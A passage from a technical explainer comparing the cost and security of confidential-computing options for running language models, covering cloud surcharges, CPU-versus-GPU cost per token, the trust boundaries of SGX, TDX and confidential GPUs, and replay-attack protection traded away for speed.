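The surcharges also do not rise with the strength of the protection. Google's surcharge per virtual CPU is twice as high for SEV, AMD's older technology, as for SEV-SNP, which also defends against a host that tampers with memory. On C3D machines, SEV adds about 19% to the price.

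Azure appears to charge nothing extra for confidential H100 machines in regions where it also offers ordinary ones. The price tracker CloudPrice lists both the confidential machine (*Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*) and the ordinary one (*Standard NC40ads H100 v5*) at $6.98 an hour in East US 2. Chrapek and colleagues rented both types and measured losses of 4.4–7.5% on the confidential one, so at equal prices protection would add only about 5–8% to the cost per token. The choice of region matters more, since the confidential machine costs $7.89 an hour in Central US. Google's customers have fewer regions to choose from, as Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists only three zones for confidential H100s, all with one GPU per machine.

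Wang and colleagues suggest that operators of similar single-H100 services start with 15–25% more throughput capacity, then test with real traffic. The extra capacity offsets throughput losses of 13–20% and, together with Google's surcharge, raises the total bill by 27–38%.

A small service may have to reserve more, because it can only add whole GPUs. If it would need three GPUs without protection, a 15% reserve means renting a fourth, which is 33% more. The suggested range is also based on average and median results for two models, so a service that promises fast responses to nearly every user should measure its slowest requests before relying on that range.

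### When a CPU is cheaper than an H100

Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of running Llama 2 7B on a confidential H100 and on a CPU with TDX. They used Google's spot prices, which apply to spare capacity that Google can take back at any time. They assumed 128 GB of memory and varied the number of processor cores.

With one request at a time, the GPU cost up to 100% more per token than the CPU. The gap shrank as the batch size grew, and the costs were about equal at 128. The CPU gained little speed beyond 32 cores, so adding more raised its cost per token.

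With longer prompts, the CPU lost its cost advantage at smaller batch sizes. At a batch size of 4, doubling the prompt length changed the GPU from 86% more expensive to 10% cheaper. The reason is probably prefill as a whole, which depends on computing speed, where the H100 has its largest lead. Chrapek and colleagues point to attention, whose work grows with the square of the prompt length, but attention scores add less than a tenth to this model's arithmetic even at 2,048 tokens.

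### How far the result depends on the assumptions

A CPU is cheaper per token only if its share of the GPU's price is smaller than its share of the GPU's speed:

CPU price / GPU price < CPU speed / GPU speed

With one user and both machines fully occupied, the CPU reaches at most 18% of the GPU's speed (first table). The GPU would cost twice as much per token only if the CPU rented for under 9% of the GPU's price. The protected C3 machine costs 46% as much as the protected H100, so at these prices the GPU is cheaper per token even for one user.

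The ETH Zurich result therefore depends on very cheap CPU time, unless the GPU in that test was much slower than Phala's. Spot prices are also a weak basis for planning. According to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing*, they can change daily, and Google recommends these machines for batch jobs and other work that can be interrupted. A chatbot would have to reload its model after each interruption.

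The study may also have understated the CPU's price. A virtual CPU on C3 is normally one of a core's two threads, so 32 full cores require 64 virtual CPUs. If Chrapek and colleagues priced each core as one virtual CPU, as their description suggests, they counted only half of the processor's price.

The assumption of 128 GB of memory, by contrast, raises the estimated cost, because the weights and the KV cache for 128 short conversations take up only about 31 GB. Google's c3-highcpu-44 has as many virtual CPUs as the standard machine but only 88 GiB of memory, and with TDX it costs $2.06 an hour, or 16% less. Older processors may also lower the cost. Chrapek and colleagues note that machines with Sapphire Rapids processors rent for almost half the price and are up to 40% slower, which would make each token at least about 17% cheaper.

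The cost comparison changes when hardware is bought instead of rented. Chrapek and colleagues list $2,130 for the 32-core processor in their smaller server, $10,710 for the 60-core one and about $30,000 for the H100. The cheaper processor costs 7% as much as the GPU, which is below the 9% threshold. These prices exclude memory, power and the rest of the server, and the GPU also needs a host processor. A company that already owns suitable Xeon servers could still find them the cheapest way to serve a few users.

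The CPU is also cheaper when demand is low. The calculations so far assume that each machine is always busy, but a rented GPU costs the same when it is idle. If either machine can handle all the traffic, the cost per token depends only on the hourly price, and the H100 costs 117% more per token than the C3 machine. Sharing a GPU would reduce idle time, but NVIDIA's confidential mode did not support splitting an H100 into smaller units when Chrapek and colleagues wrote.

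Cheaper confidential GPUs weaken the cost argument for CPUs. *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) reports a preview of confidential machines with the RTX Pro 6000. The non-confidential version with one GPU costs $2.25 an hour under flex-start, less than the C3 machine with TDX. Google's price list does not yet list a surcharge for the confidential version.

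Newer models could shift the cost comparison in favor of either CPUs or GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B reads only about 6 GB of weights to produce a token for one user, less than half of what Llama 2 7B reads, which helps a CPU with limited memory bandwidth. Models too large for one GPU are harder to compare. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s for traffic between single-GPU confidential machines, compared with 40 GB/s without protection, which makes it inefficient to split a model across them. But their CPU server also generated text too slowly for comfortable reading when it ran a 70-billion-parameter model. No published study appears to have repeated the cost comparison with current models.

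### What each system protects

| | SGX | TDX | One confidential H100 | Several confidential B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that holds the model | Encrypted | Encrypted | Access control, no encryption | Access control, no encryption |
| Software the tenant must trust | Application and small library | Whole guest operating system | Guest system, GPU driver and firmware | The same, plus the host's NVLink control software |
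| Links between chips | Encrypted between sockets | Encrypted between sockets | Encrypted to the CPU | Encrypted to the CPU and between GPUs |

Chrapek and colleagues regard CPU TEEs as more mature than confidential GPUs, with a stricter security model, and recommend them for small models with the strictest security needs. There is a strong case for SGX when the aim is to minimize trusted software, since an error anywhere in the guest operating system could expose a TDX tenant's data. Adding a confidential GPU can only increase what a TDX tenant must trust.

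A server's memory modules are much easier to reach than memory inside the GPU's package, so encrypted memory is a less decisive advantage than it looks. The two designs protect against different kinds of physical access, and readers cannot use the table to rank them.

Fabric Manager, the host software that configures the NVLink switches, is an additional weakness for tenants with several B300s. Yin and Wang explain that a tenant can see whether the links are healthy but cannot verify Fabric Manager's version, the host's configuration of it, or the routing tables that decide where NVLink traffic can go. Encryption on the links should limit what a wrong route would reveal. A tenant whose model fits on one GPU can avoid the problem by renting a single GPU without NVLink.

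Protection also depends on how operators configure the machine. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot disabled and do not claim that the set-up was secure enough for production. Their cost figures apply to the speed of that configuration, so customers should check that a production machine has the protections they are paying for.

### Replay protection given up for speed and capacity

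Encryption alone does not prevent replay, an attack in which someone who controls the memory returns an old encrypted value in place of a newer one. Early SGX processors detected replay with a tree of version numbers whose root never left the chip. The processor could check a line of memory's version against the tree each time it read the line.

An integrity tree takes up memory and adds reads. With eight branches per node, it needs seven levels to cover 128 MB of memory and eleven to cover 512 GB. Caching can avoid many of the extra reads, but every 64-byte line of memory still needs its own version number and check value. If these took up 16 bytes per line, reading a model's weights would move 25% more data. A decode step limited by memory bandwidth would then take about 25% longer, which is several times the overhead of SGX and TDX on one socket.

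Intel dropped the integrity tree when it brought SGX to large-memory servers, and TDX does not have one either. TDX can attach a short code to each memory line to detect altered data, but an attacker can restore an old line along with its old code, which is still valid. Both technologies also encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. Accepting this weaker protection made it possible to run whole language models inside a TEE at nearly full speed.

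In 2025, academic researchers showed the limits of this design by physically attacking the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory modules. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks broke SGX protections on servers with DDR4 memory. A third attack, TEE.fail, worked on newer DDR5 servers, including ones with TDX. All three require physical access to the server, and Intel treats such attacks as outside what its products protect against.

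Customers mainly worried about remote intruders or other tenants lose little from this trade-off. Those who do not trust the people with access to the data centre have more reason for concern. Using a confidential GPU does not remove that concern, because the keys and prompts still pass through the confidential VM.
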